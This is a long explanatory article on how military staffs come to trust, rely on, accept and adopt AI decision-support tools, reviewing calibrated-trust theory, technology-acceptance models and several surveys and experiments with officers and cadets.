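# Trust, culture and teamwork in the adoption of AI decision tools by military staffs

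## What does it mean for a military staff to accept an AI decision tool?

An AI decision tool, which many writers call a decision-support system, is software that gives military headquarters staff an assessment, option or recommendation that they may accept or reject. It might condense two hundred overnight reports into a page, mark a shape on a satellite image as a probable missile launcher, or rank three ways of getting a brigade across a river. A person still decides and signs the order, so the tool affects an operation only through the people who read its output. Whether it improves planning depends on the software and on those people, who work in teams, under rank, and with habits learned in a particular service and country.

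### The staff and its branches

A military staff is the group of officers, enlisted personnel and civilians who gather information, make plans and advise a commander. The commander decides and carries the responsibility. When staff officers send out orders, they do so in the commander's name.

The US Army and most NATO forces divide their staffs into numbered branches. ARSOF History's *The General Staff System* lists the US Army's branches as personnel (1), intelligence (2), operations and training (3), logistics (4), civil-military operations (5) and signals (6). Its use of 5 is outdated. Current US Army staffs use 5 for plans and 9 for civil-military operations. A letter before the number shows the level: S for a battalion or brigade, G for a division or larger formation, and J for a joint headquarters, which commands forces from more than one service. For example, the S2, G2 and J2 all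 handle intelligence, but at different levels.

A chief of staff (in smaller units, an executive officer) supervises all the branches, and each branch has its own hierarchy. A captain may run intelligence for a battalion and a colonel for a corps, with junior officers, sergeants and civilian analysts under them. An analyst who doubts a tool's output usually has to persuade a section head, who has to persuade someone more senior, before the doubt reaches the commander.

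The people on that ladder may also be new to one another. *JP 3-33 Joint Task Force Headquarters*, in the edition of this US doctrine that the Pentagon replaced in 2022, favors forming the headquarters for a new operation by adding people to an existing single-service headquarters. An Army corps headquarters might take in officers from the air force, special operations and several allied countries. The doctrine warns that a headquarters needs time to receive and train these arrivals before it works as a team, and that the mission may not allow much of it.

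### From mission analysis to a finished order

Suppose a government orders a joint headquarters to evacuate its citizens from a port city threatened by a hostile militia. The headquarters forms a planning team from several branches, normally under the plans or operations directorate. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, the short version of US joint planning doctrine, sets out seven steps. In this case, they would run roughly as follows.

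1. **Planning initiation.** The order arrives, and the commander and staff work out how much time they have.
2. **Mission analysis.** The team establishes what the government wants, what it has forbidden, how many citizens are in the city, what forces are available and what the militia could do. Where facts are missing, the team writes down assumptions.
3. **Course of action development.** The team drafts different ways of doing the job: by sea from the harbour, by air from the airfield, or by road to the border.
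4. **Course of action analysis and wargaming.** Officers play each option through move by move, with someone acting as the militia.
5. **Course of action comparison.** The team scores the options against criteria such as speed and risk to civilians.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander picks one, changes one, or sends the team back.
7. **Plan or order development.** The staff turn the choice into instructions that ships, aircraft and ground units can carry out.

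In practice, planners return to earlier steps, for example when the wargame shows that the harbour is too shallow for the ships. NATO headquarters follow a parallel doctrine, *AJP-5*.

A staff can use AI decision tools at nearly every step of planning. During mission analysis, a language model can summarise embassy cables and intelligence reports, and fusion software can combine radar tracks, satellite images and ships' transponder signals into one map. Later, a model can propose courses of action, play the militia in the wargame, rank the options against the commander's criteria, or draft sections of the order.

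We should expect software to do some of these jobs better than others. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human beings. A ship's sailing time is the first kind and the militia's reaction to the ship is the second, but a staff officer may see both on the same screen in the same typeface. For predictions about people, CSET finds that developers lack both accurate models and directly observed data. Some uncertainty about an enemy's next move would remain however good the data became. CSET also warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

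By late 2026 the tools most firmly in use are data platforms that combine sensor feeds, reports and maps. M.L.R. Smith reports in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that NATO declared its version of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and targeting platform, fully operational in August. He adds that the US Department of Defense's priorities for faster AI adoption include decision support, operational planning, intelligence and logistics. Public evidence on language models as planning assistants comes mostly from classrooms and experiments. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used one in several planning exercises, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) describes an AI-supported wargame at the US Army's staff college in November 2025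 and the GenWar project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which uses language models to write and review exercise scenarios. The article says the wargame helped novice planners use doctrine better, but it is not a neutral source because it also argues for making such wargames the college's default. Another article in Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on experiments at the US Army War College, questioned whether language models in their role at the time suited operational and strategic planning at all.

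### Trust, reliance, acceptance and adoption

People who write about these tools often use four words interchangeably, even though a headquarters can have any one of the things those words describe without the others.

*Trust* in a tool is the expectation that it will perform as needed when the user is exposed to the consequences of its errors. An officer who expects the software to be right about an unimportant question is not trusting it, because an error would have no serious consequences. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work on the subject cites, likewise defines trust as an attitude about whether an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability.

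Interpersonal trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because of a judgement about that person's ability, goodwill and integrity. Software has no goodwill to judge, and some philosophers and computer scientists prefer not to use the word "trust" for it. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study of future military command for the British defence institute RUSI, keeps the word but defines trusting an AI system as holding positive expectations of its behaviour without supposing that it intends anything. That definition seems sensible, as long as nobody forgets that it leaves out motive. A tool that misleads an officer has malfunctioned, or someone has used it for the wrong job, but it has not betrayed the officer's trust as a colleague would have.

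*Reliance* is what the user does with the advice. Lee and See place it at the end of a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so other factors can still prevent reliance. For example, a logistics major in the evacuation headquarters may have checked the tool's fuel estimates in a dozen exercises and think them excellent. But the tool runs on a separate classified network, and she would have to retype the details of every vehicle, so she does the sum on a spreadsheet. Lee and See recognised that operators may lack the time to engage automation or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Users can also rely on a tool they don't trust. A captain on the night watch has little trust in the tool's threat ranking, but his briefing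 starts in ten minutes and he has nothing else, so he pastes it into the slides.

*Acceptance* is a user's willingness to make the tool part of normal work. Users can accept a tool and still often disagree with its outputs. An intelligence sergeant who opens the summarising tool at the start of every shift, and complains when it is down, has accepted it, even if she throws out a third of its summaries.

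*Adoption* is an organisation's acquisition and regular use of a tool. Engelbert and Graeml (2014), in *IT acceptance*, point out that adopting something means choosing it, and that in most workplaces the organisation chooses and the end user has no option. A defence ministry can therefore adopt a tool that its planners do not accept. It can buy the licences and order every headquarters to pass its plans through the new system, but the planners may still do their real thinking on a whiteboard and type in the result at the end.

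Adoption, trust and reliance require different kinds of evidence. Smith's article mentions some 550 people using Maven at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which is good evidence of adoption and exposure to the system, but weak evidence of what those people thought of it or did with its output. A questionnaire can measure trust or the intention to use a tool. To study reliance, a researcher has to record both the tool's advice and what the user did after receiving it.

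### Calibrated trust and its two failures

More trust is not always better. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted the navigation system too much. The system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe some paper mills where operators, who perhaps had too little trust in automatic controllers, rejected them and so gave up much of their benefit.

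*Calibrated* trust matches how reliable the tool is for the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the tool's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. An officer who trusts a tool that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole system. The logistics major would show high functional specificity if she believed the sailing times but doubted the militia forecast. Many staff officers will have met the tool only as a single product with a single name, so they can easily make the mistake of trusting all its functions equally.

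Lee and See name three kinds of information people need to calibrate their trust: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Balis and O'Neill use a similar list of purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and add the organisation around the tool, which they consider the hardest part to get right and arguably the most critical. They start from the premise that trust at every level, from operators to the public, is essential to effective adoption. They drew on the literature and on interviews with experts and users, so the premise is informed, but it is not a finding.

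Trusting a tool more than its reliability warrants usually leads to *automation bias*, which means following the tool's wrong advice or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users who defer to a system's output even with contrary evidence in front of them. The *Royal Majesty* is an example of a missed problem, since no alarm prompted the crew to look again. Trusting a tool too little leads to *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is better than one's own judgement.

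But both terms describe behaviour, which has causes besides trust. The night-watch captain who pasted in a bad ranking followed wrong advice because he was short of time, not because he trusted the tool too much. A remedy aimed at his attitude, such as a lecture on the limits of AI, would probably not help him.

### An analyst, a tool and a thousand boats

A numerical example helps show what good calibration would look like. Suppose an analyst in the evacuation headquarters must judge whether each boat leaving the port carries armed men. Working alone, the analyst is right 70 per cent of the time and the tool 85 per cent. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the analyst is equally likely to be wrong whether the tool is right or wrong.

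Out of 1,000 boats, the analyst and the tool are both right on 595 (0.70 × 0.85) and both wrong on 45 (0.30 × 0.15). They disagree on the other 360. The tool is right on 255 of those, or about 71 per cent, and the analyst is right on the remaining 105.

An analyst who never follows the tool gets 700 boats right, and one who always follows it gets 850. If the analyst has no way of learning more, always following is the better policy, and an officer who refuses on principle gives the headquarters 150 fewer correct answers. If the analyst can send a drone for a closer look, the disagreements show where to send it. A perfect check of the 360 boats on which analyst and tool disagree would bring the total to 955, and a check that is right nine times in ten would bring it to 919. Any check that is right more than 71 per cent of the time beats deferring to the tool, although it would take 360 drone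 flights and the commander may want the drones elsewhere. When checking is possible, always following the tool and never following it are both poor policies, because each ignores the information in the disagreements.

The calculation also shows why algorithm aversion is hard to measure. Some experiments count every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. But an analyst who checks a disputed boat and gets a misleading picture may wrongly overrule the tool because of that picture, not because of any dislike of algorithms.

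The assumption that the analyst and the tool err independently is optimistic, because both may depend on a shipping register that smugglers have falsified. CSET lists deception and uneven sensor coverage among the causes of skewed military data. In the table, the two accuracies stay at 70 and 85 per cent, and only the number of boats that both get wrong changes.

| Boats on which both are wrong | Disagreements | Tool right when they disagree | Answer right when they agree | Total right after a perfect check of every disagreement |
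|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (independent errors) | 360 | 71% | 93% | 955 |
| 100 (some shared errors) | 250 | 80% | 87% | 900 |
| 150 (the analyst shares every error the tool makes) | 150 | 100% | 82% | 850 |

As shared errors increase, the tool is right in more of its disagreements with the analyst, so it looks better to anyone who reviews only the disputed cases. Agreement between the two also becomes weaker evidence that they are right. In the bottom row, the analyst adds nothing, and all of the tool's mistakes are among the boats on which the two agreed and nobody sent a drone. A staff would have to review a sample of the agreed cases as well to find out which row describes them.

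How often the tool is right in a disagreement also depends on how common armed boats are. The 71 per cent is an average over both kinds of disagreement. If only 50 of the 1,000 boats carry armed men, and the tool and the analyst are each as accurate on armed boats as on unarmed ones, the tool is right only about 11 per cent of the time when it answers "armed" and the analyst answers "unarmed". When the answers are reversed, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. A rule such as "trust the tool, it is 85 per cent accurate" would therefore be badly misleading for the alarms that people care most about.

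### Why people take up a tool

Calibration is about whether use is justified. Separate research on office software examines whether people will use a system at all. Its best-known product is the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Venkatesh et al. (2003) presented in *User Acceptance of IT*. They tested eight earlier models on data from four organisations, collected in three rounds over six months. The models explained between 17 and 53 per cent of the variance in people's intentions to use a system. Venkatesh et al. then merged them into UTAUT, which has four main factors.

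Expected performance is the belief that the system will help with the job. A typical questionnaire item is "Using the system increases my productivity." Expected effort is how easy the person thinks the system is to use. Social influence is the person's belief that people who matter to them think they should use it. Supporting conditions are the equipment, training and help that the person believes the organisation provides. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary change how strongly these factors affect acceptance.

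The factors also act at different times. In the data, effort mattered just after training, and its effect faded as people got used to the system. Once the model included effort, supporting conditions had little effect on people's intentions, but they did affect whether people used the system. This fits the case of the logistics major, whose obstacle was her separate network rather than her intentions.

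Social influence is the factor that matters most in a headquarters. All the measures of it had a significant effect where use was compulsory, but none did where use was voluntary. Venkatesh et al. attribute the difference to compliance. When people are free to choose, the views of others work indirectly, by changing what a person believes about the system or by attaching status to it. When use is compulsory, people also comply with what others want, and do so more readily if those others can reward or punish them. A staff officer may face this pressure from the person who writes their next evaluation report.

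In the study, the effect faded as people gained experience and could judge the system for themselves. It might last longer in a joint headquarters, where new people keep arriving and many won't have used the tool before. This is a guess based on the theory, which was developed from workplace software of two decades ago, and the study did not test it on soldiers.

A more basic limit of UTAUT is that it predicts intention and use without regard to whether the tool is any good. CSET warns that organisations can come to over-rely on decision-support systems because they seem easy to use, especially in extreme situations when people are willing to take more risks. A simple screen, a helpful support desk and an enthusiastic chief of staff would all increase use of the boat-spotting tool, whether it was right 85 per cent of the time or 55, at least until somebody checked its results.

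## What do officers say would make them trust AI?

Senior American officers say they would trust a military AI system more if it were highly precise, killed few civilians and left a person some control over it. This is the main finding of *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which reports on probably the most detailed survey of officers on the question. Paul Lushenko, an assistant professor at the US Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose future generals and admirals from this group. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article on the same survey.

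### How a conjoint experiment works

If a researcher asks officers whether accuracy, the law and civilian lives matter to them, most will probably say yes to all three. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem. The researcher writes complete descriptions of something, varies several features at random from one description to the next, and asks only for an overall rating of each. The researcher can then work out from the ratings which features made a difference. Respondents never have to rank the features, and they have less chance to give the answer that makes them look good.

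Lushenko's descriptions had nine features: the platform (ground, air or space), the purpose (strikes, or non-lethal work such as collecting intelligence), the precision, the degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulator, and another country that used the same technology. For example, one officer might have read about an airborne system that collects intelligence with substantial precision, under partial human control. Its use kills 20 to 22 civilians, saves at most two soldiers and contributes a lot to the mission. The United States regulates the system, and France uses it too. All nine features would be drawn again for the next scenario.

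Each officer rated nine such scenarios from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), which produced over 800 ratings. Lushenko also showed one scenario twice, before and after the other nine, and the officers' two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time, so they were not answering at random.

The main statistic is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. It measures how much the average rating changes when one feature switches from a baseline level to another level, averaged over everything else that might be in the scenario:

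AMCE(*a* versus *b*) = average over all *z* of [mean trust(*a*, *z*) − mean trust(*b*, *z*)]

Here *a* might be maximum precision, *b* moderate precision, and *z* any combination of the other eight features. A computer drew the features at random, so the scenarios with maximum precision were otherwise much like those with moderate precision, and the difference in average trust between them is a good estimate of the effect. Average trust was 0.70 at maximum precision and 0.59 at moderate precision, so the estimated effect is 0.11.

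Lushenko rescaled the five-point ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale became 0.25. An effect of 0.11 is therefore 0.44 of a point, which raised the average rating from about 3.4 to 3.8. The average would rise by that much if 44 officers in every 100 raised their rating by one point and the rest did not change theirs. The AMCE here is a change in the average rating, so it does not mean that maximum precision led another 11 per cent of officers to trust the AI. Lushenko describes it as a change in the probability of trust, but that reading suits surveys in which people answer yes or no.

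### What raised and lowered trust

The table gives the main results. A dash marks the baseline level, and the last column converts each effect back to the five-point scale.

| Feature | Level | Average trust, 0 to 1 (95% interval) | Effect against baseline | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 (0.56–0.63) | – | – |
| Precision | Maximum | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | +0.11 | +0.44 |
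| Purpose (baseline: strikes) | Protection | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Purpose (baseline: strikes) | Intelligence collection | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Autonomy | Partial human control | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | – | – |
| Autonomy | Full autonomy | 0.59 (0.56–0.62) | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Civilian deaths (baseline: 0–2) | Highest level | 0.47 (0.43–0.50) | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Contribution to mission (baseline: medium) | High | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | +0.05 | +0.20 |
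| Regulation (baseline: none) | International | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | +0.09 | +0.36 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. The figures imply that the average score fell from about 0.78 when the technology killed no more than two civilians, or just over 4 on the original scale, to a little under 3 on that scale at the highest level of deaths. The size of an effect in a conjoint experiment depends on how far apart the researcher sets the levels, and the gap between two deaths and hundreds is enormous, so the results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision. A version that compared a nearly useless system with a perfect one might have produced a much larger effect for precision.

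Precision affected trust almost entirely at its highest level. Substantial precision scored 0.62, and its interval of 0.59 to 0.65 overlaps the interval for moderate precision. One officer wrote that a strike system with no accountable human would need to be more than 95 per cent accurate. If other officers think the same way, improving a tool from mediocre to good may do little to increase their trust.

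Officers trusted systems under partial human control more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Trust also depended on the system's purpose. Full autonomy combined with strikes lowered trust by 0.12, while partial control combined with communications relay or protection raised it by 0.11. The effect of saving soldiers was less clear. Average trust was 0.58 when the technology saved the fewest soldiers, and several officers commented that they had weighed civilian deaths against soldiers saved. One would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Trust fell once civilian deaths rose above 20 to 22, however much the system contributed to the mission.

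US regulation scored 0.66 (0.63–0.69), almost the same as international regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports less emphasis on international regulation than Lushenko gives it. Officers seem to have wanted a regulator, but their ratings do not show that they cared much which one. Officers who favoured congressional approval for AI also gave ratings 0.14 higher. Lushenko did not vary this opinion, which officers already held, so the higher ratings may reflect some other difference between the officers.

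Two of Lushenko's nine predictions failed. The platform made no difference, and neither did which other country was using the technology, even when it was China or Russia.

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Lushenko treated results as significant at the 10 per cent level, and the nine features allow at least 22 comparisons with a baseline. Even if none of the features mattered, about two comparisons would pass that test on average. The results for maximum precision, full autonomy and civilian deaths are much stronger and would pass a stricter test, but those for protection and congressional approval might not.

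The officers' overall trust in AI seems lukewarm, although Lushenko concludes that they remain sceptical. Except in the worst case for civilians, every average he quotes is above 0.5, the midpoint of the rescaled scale, and most are between 0.58 and 0.70. These averages also depend on the mix of scenarios, and a survey with fewer scenarios in which many civilians die would have produced a higher overall average.

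### What the officers were rating

The survey is weaker evidence about planning teams using AI decision tools than the paper's title suggests. Officers were asked to imagine the US Army using "a new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war against an equally strong opponent. The instructions did not mention a headquarters, a plan or a recommendation. An officer could reasonably have pictured a drone, and features such as the platform and the number of civilians killed would have encouraged that. The Modern War Institute article presents the same survey as evidence about working alongside machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 paper presents it as evidence about strategic decisions in the war room.

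Lushenko defends the wider reading by arguing that officers probably weigh the same factors at every level of war, and he invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the survey with scenarios about strategic deliberations. This would be worth doing because a tool that ranks courses of action, unlike a drone, kills nobody directly. Its errors can harm civilians only after several people have read, edited and approved a plan. The findings on precision and partial control seem most likely to apply to such tools, since both make sense for any system that gives advice, but the finding on civilian deaths is harder to transfer.

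A deeper problem is that the scenarios told officers in advance how precise the technology was, how many people it killed and how much it helped. Trust in a tool, as Lee and See use the term, is an attitude formed under uncertainty. An intelligence officer reading a threat assessment doesn't know how precise it is, and will learn whether it was right only later, if ever. The officers in Lushenko's survey were closer to judging a system's record than to deciding whether to depend on it. The survey therefore shows what officers would want to know about a tool, but not whether they could tell a precise tool from an imprecise one.

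Officers' trust ratings also don't show whether they would rely on AI. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers in his study had no advice to follow or reject, unlike the West Point cadets in another team's experiment.

The sample and the date also limit these findings. The officers were volunteers at two colleges, and the Modern War Institute article says they do not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. They answered eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, before language models were widely used in the military. Experience with such models since then could have raised or lowered their trust.

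The choice of features limits the findings as much as the choice of participants does. All nine features describe the machine, its results or its legal and political setting, and none describes the colleague who recommends the tool, the section head who insists on it, or the officer's training. A conjoint experiment can only detect the influence of things it varies, so this one cannot show whether an officer's colleagues matter more than a gain in precision.

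### Cadets and British officers

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The Modern War Institute article reports that the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. This may be because the cadets were younger or because they had far less experience of what happens after a target is misidentified, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

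*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) addresses the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. Lushenko (2026) cites it in support of his finding that military personnel do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. If he is right, greater trust in AI among cadets does not mean they want to remove people from the process.

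Lushenko also writes that senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College judge AI by largely the same factors as his own respondents, and cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*. But that study is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's physical or mental performance beyond normal human limits. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about nine ethical principles, including informed consent, privacy, transparency and accountability, and international law. There is some overlap with Lushenko's list, but officers' views on augmenting soldiers are a poor guide to what they would think of software that ranks three ways of crossing a river. The study gives little reason to believe that the American results hold in Britain.

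### Approval without trust

An officer can want the military to have a technology without trusting it. Lushenko found signs of this in a separate experiment at the same two war colleges, also in October 2023, and described it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023). This time each officer read one scenario. Four groups read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a baseline scenario that didn't specify the level of decision or the type of oversight. The officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it on a scale from 1 to 5.

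Officers' support for AI differed most clearly from their trust in it when the AI made tactical decisions under machine oversight. Lushenko calls this "minotaur warfare" because the machine is the head and the soldiers are the body. Support was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the baseline group, the highest of any group, and it exceeded trust by a statistically significant margin. Lushenko suggests that officers expect such systems to find and strike targets faster than an enemy can, and may feel obliged to support a way of fighting that goes against their own preferences.

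The mismatch is not always the serious problem he calls it. The boat-spotting tool was well worth having, even though a sensible analyst would have checked its disputed answers. A staff officer would be right both to approve of buying such a tool and to distrust many of its outputs. But this is true only when somebody can check those outputs. In minotaur warfare the machine does the overseeing, so an officer who supports the system without trusting it has no obvious way to act on the doubt.

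The group closest to users of an AI decision tool read about strategic decisions under human oversight. Their trust was 10.5 per cent lower than the baseline group's, although the difference was significant in only one of Lushenko's two statistical tests. When the machine also did the overseeing, trust fell by 18.8 per cent and support by 18.3 per cent. A promise of human oversight therefore reduced officers' discomfort with AI in strategy but did not remove it.

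Finnish officers show a similar mixture of support and reserve. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in the 2026 proceedings of the European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security. The 134 respondents, 69 per cent of those invited, came from every branch of the defence forces and from the Border Guard.

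Most officers thought that AI should do more than routine data collection and monitoring. Several wrote that limiting it to those tasks would deliberately weaken Finland's own forces. That view was markedly stronger in autumn 2025, when most comments called for using AI as widely as possible to avoid giving an adversary the advantage. The officers were more careful when Turunen and Keinonen asked whether they could rely directly on an AI-made common operational picture, the shared map of friendly and enemy forces that a headquarters works from. Many said they could, but only if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Others said "not yet", or wanted a person to interpret the picture first.

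These conditions are similar to Lee and See's requirements for calibrated trust. They go further than Lushenko's survey because the Finns wanted to see the evidence, while the officers surveyed had to accept the stated precision without it.

The Finnish and American respondents seem to disagree about rivals, but they answered different questions. Turunen and Keinonen's Finnish respondents were mostly explaining why they approved, and they gave Russia's use of AI as a main reason to adopt it. The American war college students were asked about trust, and their ratings did not change with the country that shared the technology. A rival's progress is a good reason to acquire a tool, but not to believe its output. Lushenko's other experiment complicates this a little, since officers who feared falling behind in an AI arms race did report more trust. But that was a correlation between two opinions,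 and the effect disappeared when he varied the rival at random.

Respondents to the Finnish survey had to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two likely reasons for hesitation. The 2023 and 2025 replies came from different classes, so the apparent change may partly reflect who was on the course.

### From ratings to decisions

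The newest large study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a much more realistic tool. Its two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, tested how a close replica of an AI decision-support system for targeting affected decisions about strikes. The abstract, reprinted on Schneier's security blog in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. It also reports that features explaining the recommendation reduced the aversion.

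Both results fit what the American and Finnish officers said they wanted. People were warier of AI when civilians were at risk, and more willing to accept it when they could see some of the basis for its recommendations. According to a reader who summarised the paper under Schneier's post, the experiments compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts, and the explanations consisted of three items of source data. If that is right, the feature that helped was a form of traceability, which lets a user check where an output came from, and it did not have to reveal how the model reasoned. A planning tool could do the same by linking each line of a summary to the report behind it.

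An explanation that reduces aversion might lead people to accept more good recommendations, more bad ones, or both. Only the first outcome would bring their trust closer to how reliable the system is. According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging.

Another reader of the post raised a harder objection. The paper mentions reports that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds, which sounds like the opposite of aversion. The reader wondered whether the participants in the experiments had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They may have, but the two observations are compatible even if they behaved naturally. An operator who would rather have a human analyst's word can still approve a machine's recommendation in 20 seconds if the queue of targets is long and a superior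 wants it cleared.

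## What do future officers do when AI advice conflicts with their own judgement?

Future officers mostly keep their own answer. In a May 2025 experiment by researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy at West Point, cadets at the academy seldom changed a decision after receiving advice. They followed wrong advice from an AI about half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. Defense One credited training with the result in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. The evidence that cadets behaved differently from the public is fairly good, but the evidence that training was the reason is much weaker.

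### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) designed the task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* and gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The West Point version follows the same steps.

1. **Practice.** Participants see five aircraft and decide whether each belongs to their own country or an adversary. They compare the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail with a guide. There is no time limit, and they learn at once whether they were right.
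2. **First answer.** Ten real rounds follow, with ten or seven seconds for each aircraft. In the first five, the features are partly obscured but a careful person can still work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features is completely hidden.
3. **Advice.** A "team member" identifies the aircraft as friendly or enemy. A computer decides at random whether this adviser is an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it has had "extensive testing and training" or is still being tested, and whether its advice is right.
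4. **Final answer.** Participants see their first answer again and either keep it or switch.

Suppose a cadet identifies an aircraft in a picture as friendly, then reads that an AI algorithm, still in testing, has identified it as an enemy. The cadet has to decide whether to believe the picture or the message, so the final answer measures reliance on the AI's advice. In about one round in nine, no advice arrives and the first answer stands.

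The researchers emailed cadets on a West Point course and offered them a tiny amount of course credit to complete a voluntary survey, which 236 of them (44.6 per cent) did. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

### What the cadets did

The error rates in the table cover only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The switching rates cover advice from both AI and human analysts.

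| Measure | Share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | All rounds analysed (516 and 1,592) | 3.9% (20 rounds) | 9.0% (143 rounds) |
| Rejected correct advice | All rounds analysed | 44.4% (229 rounds) | 45.1% (718 rounds) |
| Followed wrong advice, as predicted by a statistical model | Rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | Rounds with that description | 8.5% | 11.7% |
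| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | Rounds with that description | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The 3.9 per cent figure understates how easily cadets were misled, because it is a share of all the rounds analysed, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The statistical model excludes those rounds and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. A cadet who received wrong advice had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of following it (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1), against 18.2 per cent for a member of the public (15.0 to 21.3). The difference is probably real, although the cadets made only 20 such errors.

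Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' reliance had better resolution, at least for differences in reliability that someone had described to them. But the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one, because the computer chose right and wrong advice at random for both. The experiment can't show whether cadets would notice that a real tool was good or bad. Participants read a short message and a description of the adviser's testing, and never used a chatbot, although *Defense One* describes cadets as looking at the tool's own confidence indicators and being less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot".

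The paper gives two conflicting sets of overall switching rates, and the researchers do not explain the difference. A summary table gives 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public, while the text gives 0.065 and 0.116. The 8.5 and 4.6 per cent in the table above average about 6.5, which is consistent with the lower set. Cadets switched less than the public in both sets, but neither cadet figure can be safely quoted as the rate at which cadets change their minds.

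Cadets switched much less than the public, although their general trust in AI was slightly higher, at 0.61 against 0.59 on an index from 0 to 1. They were more sceptical on one relevant question, whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who thought it was outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

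### What the error rates measure

The researchers count following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The second label is doubtful here because cadets switched answers after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Any aversion they had was to advice in general. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their first answers.

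The analysis may also have miscounted how often the AI and participants disagreed. The researchers describe looking for cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The design should have produced about 524 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). Advice that is right or wrong at random would contradict the first answer in half of these, or about 262. But the analysis covers 516 rounds. The public's total of 1,592 is also close to the 1,560 expected for all easier rounds with AI advice. The totals seem to include rounds in which the AI and the participant agreed.

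This matters because the researchers define following advice as switching to it. A cadet might always do what the AI recommends and also be right first time in 80 per cent of rounds. In 100 rounds the AI is right 50 times, and in 40 of those the cadet has already given the same answer, so cannot switch to it. If each of those 40 counts as a rejection, a cadet who always follows the advice has an algorithm aversion rate of 40 per cent, close to the 44.4 per cent in the results.

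On this reading, we can learn little from the near-equal rejection rates about whether the groups used good advice equally well. The cadets may have done better than the figures suggest. They were probably right more often initially, so more of their apparent rejections would have been agreements with the advice. They would also have had more chances to be misled, since only someone with a right answer can switch to a wrong one.

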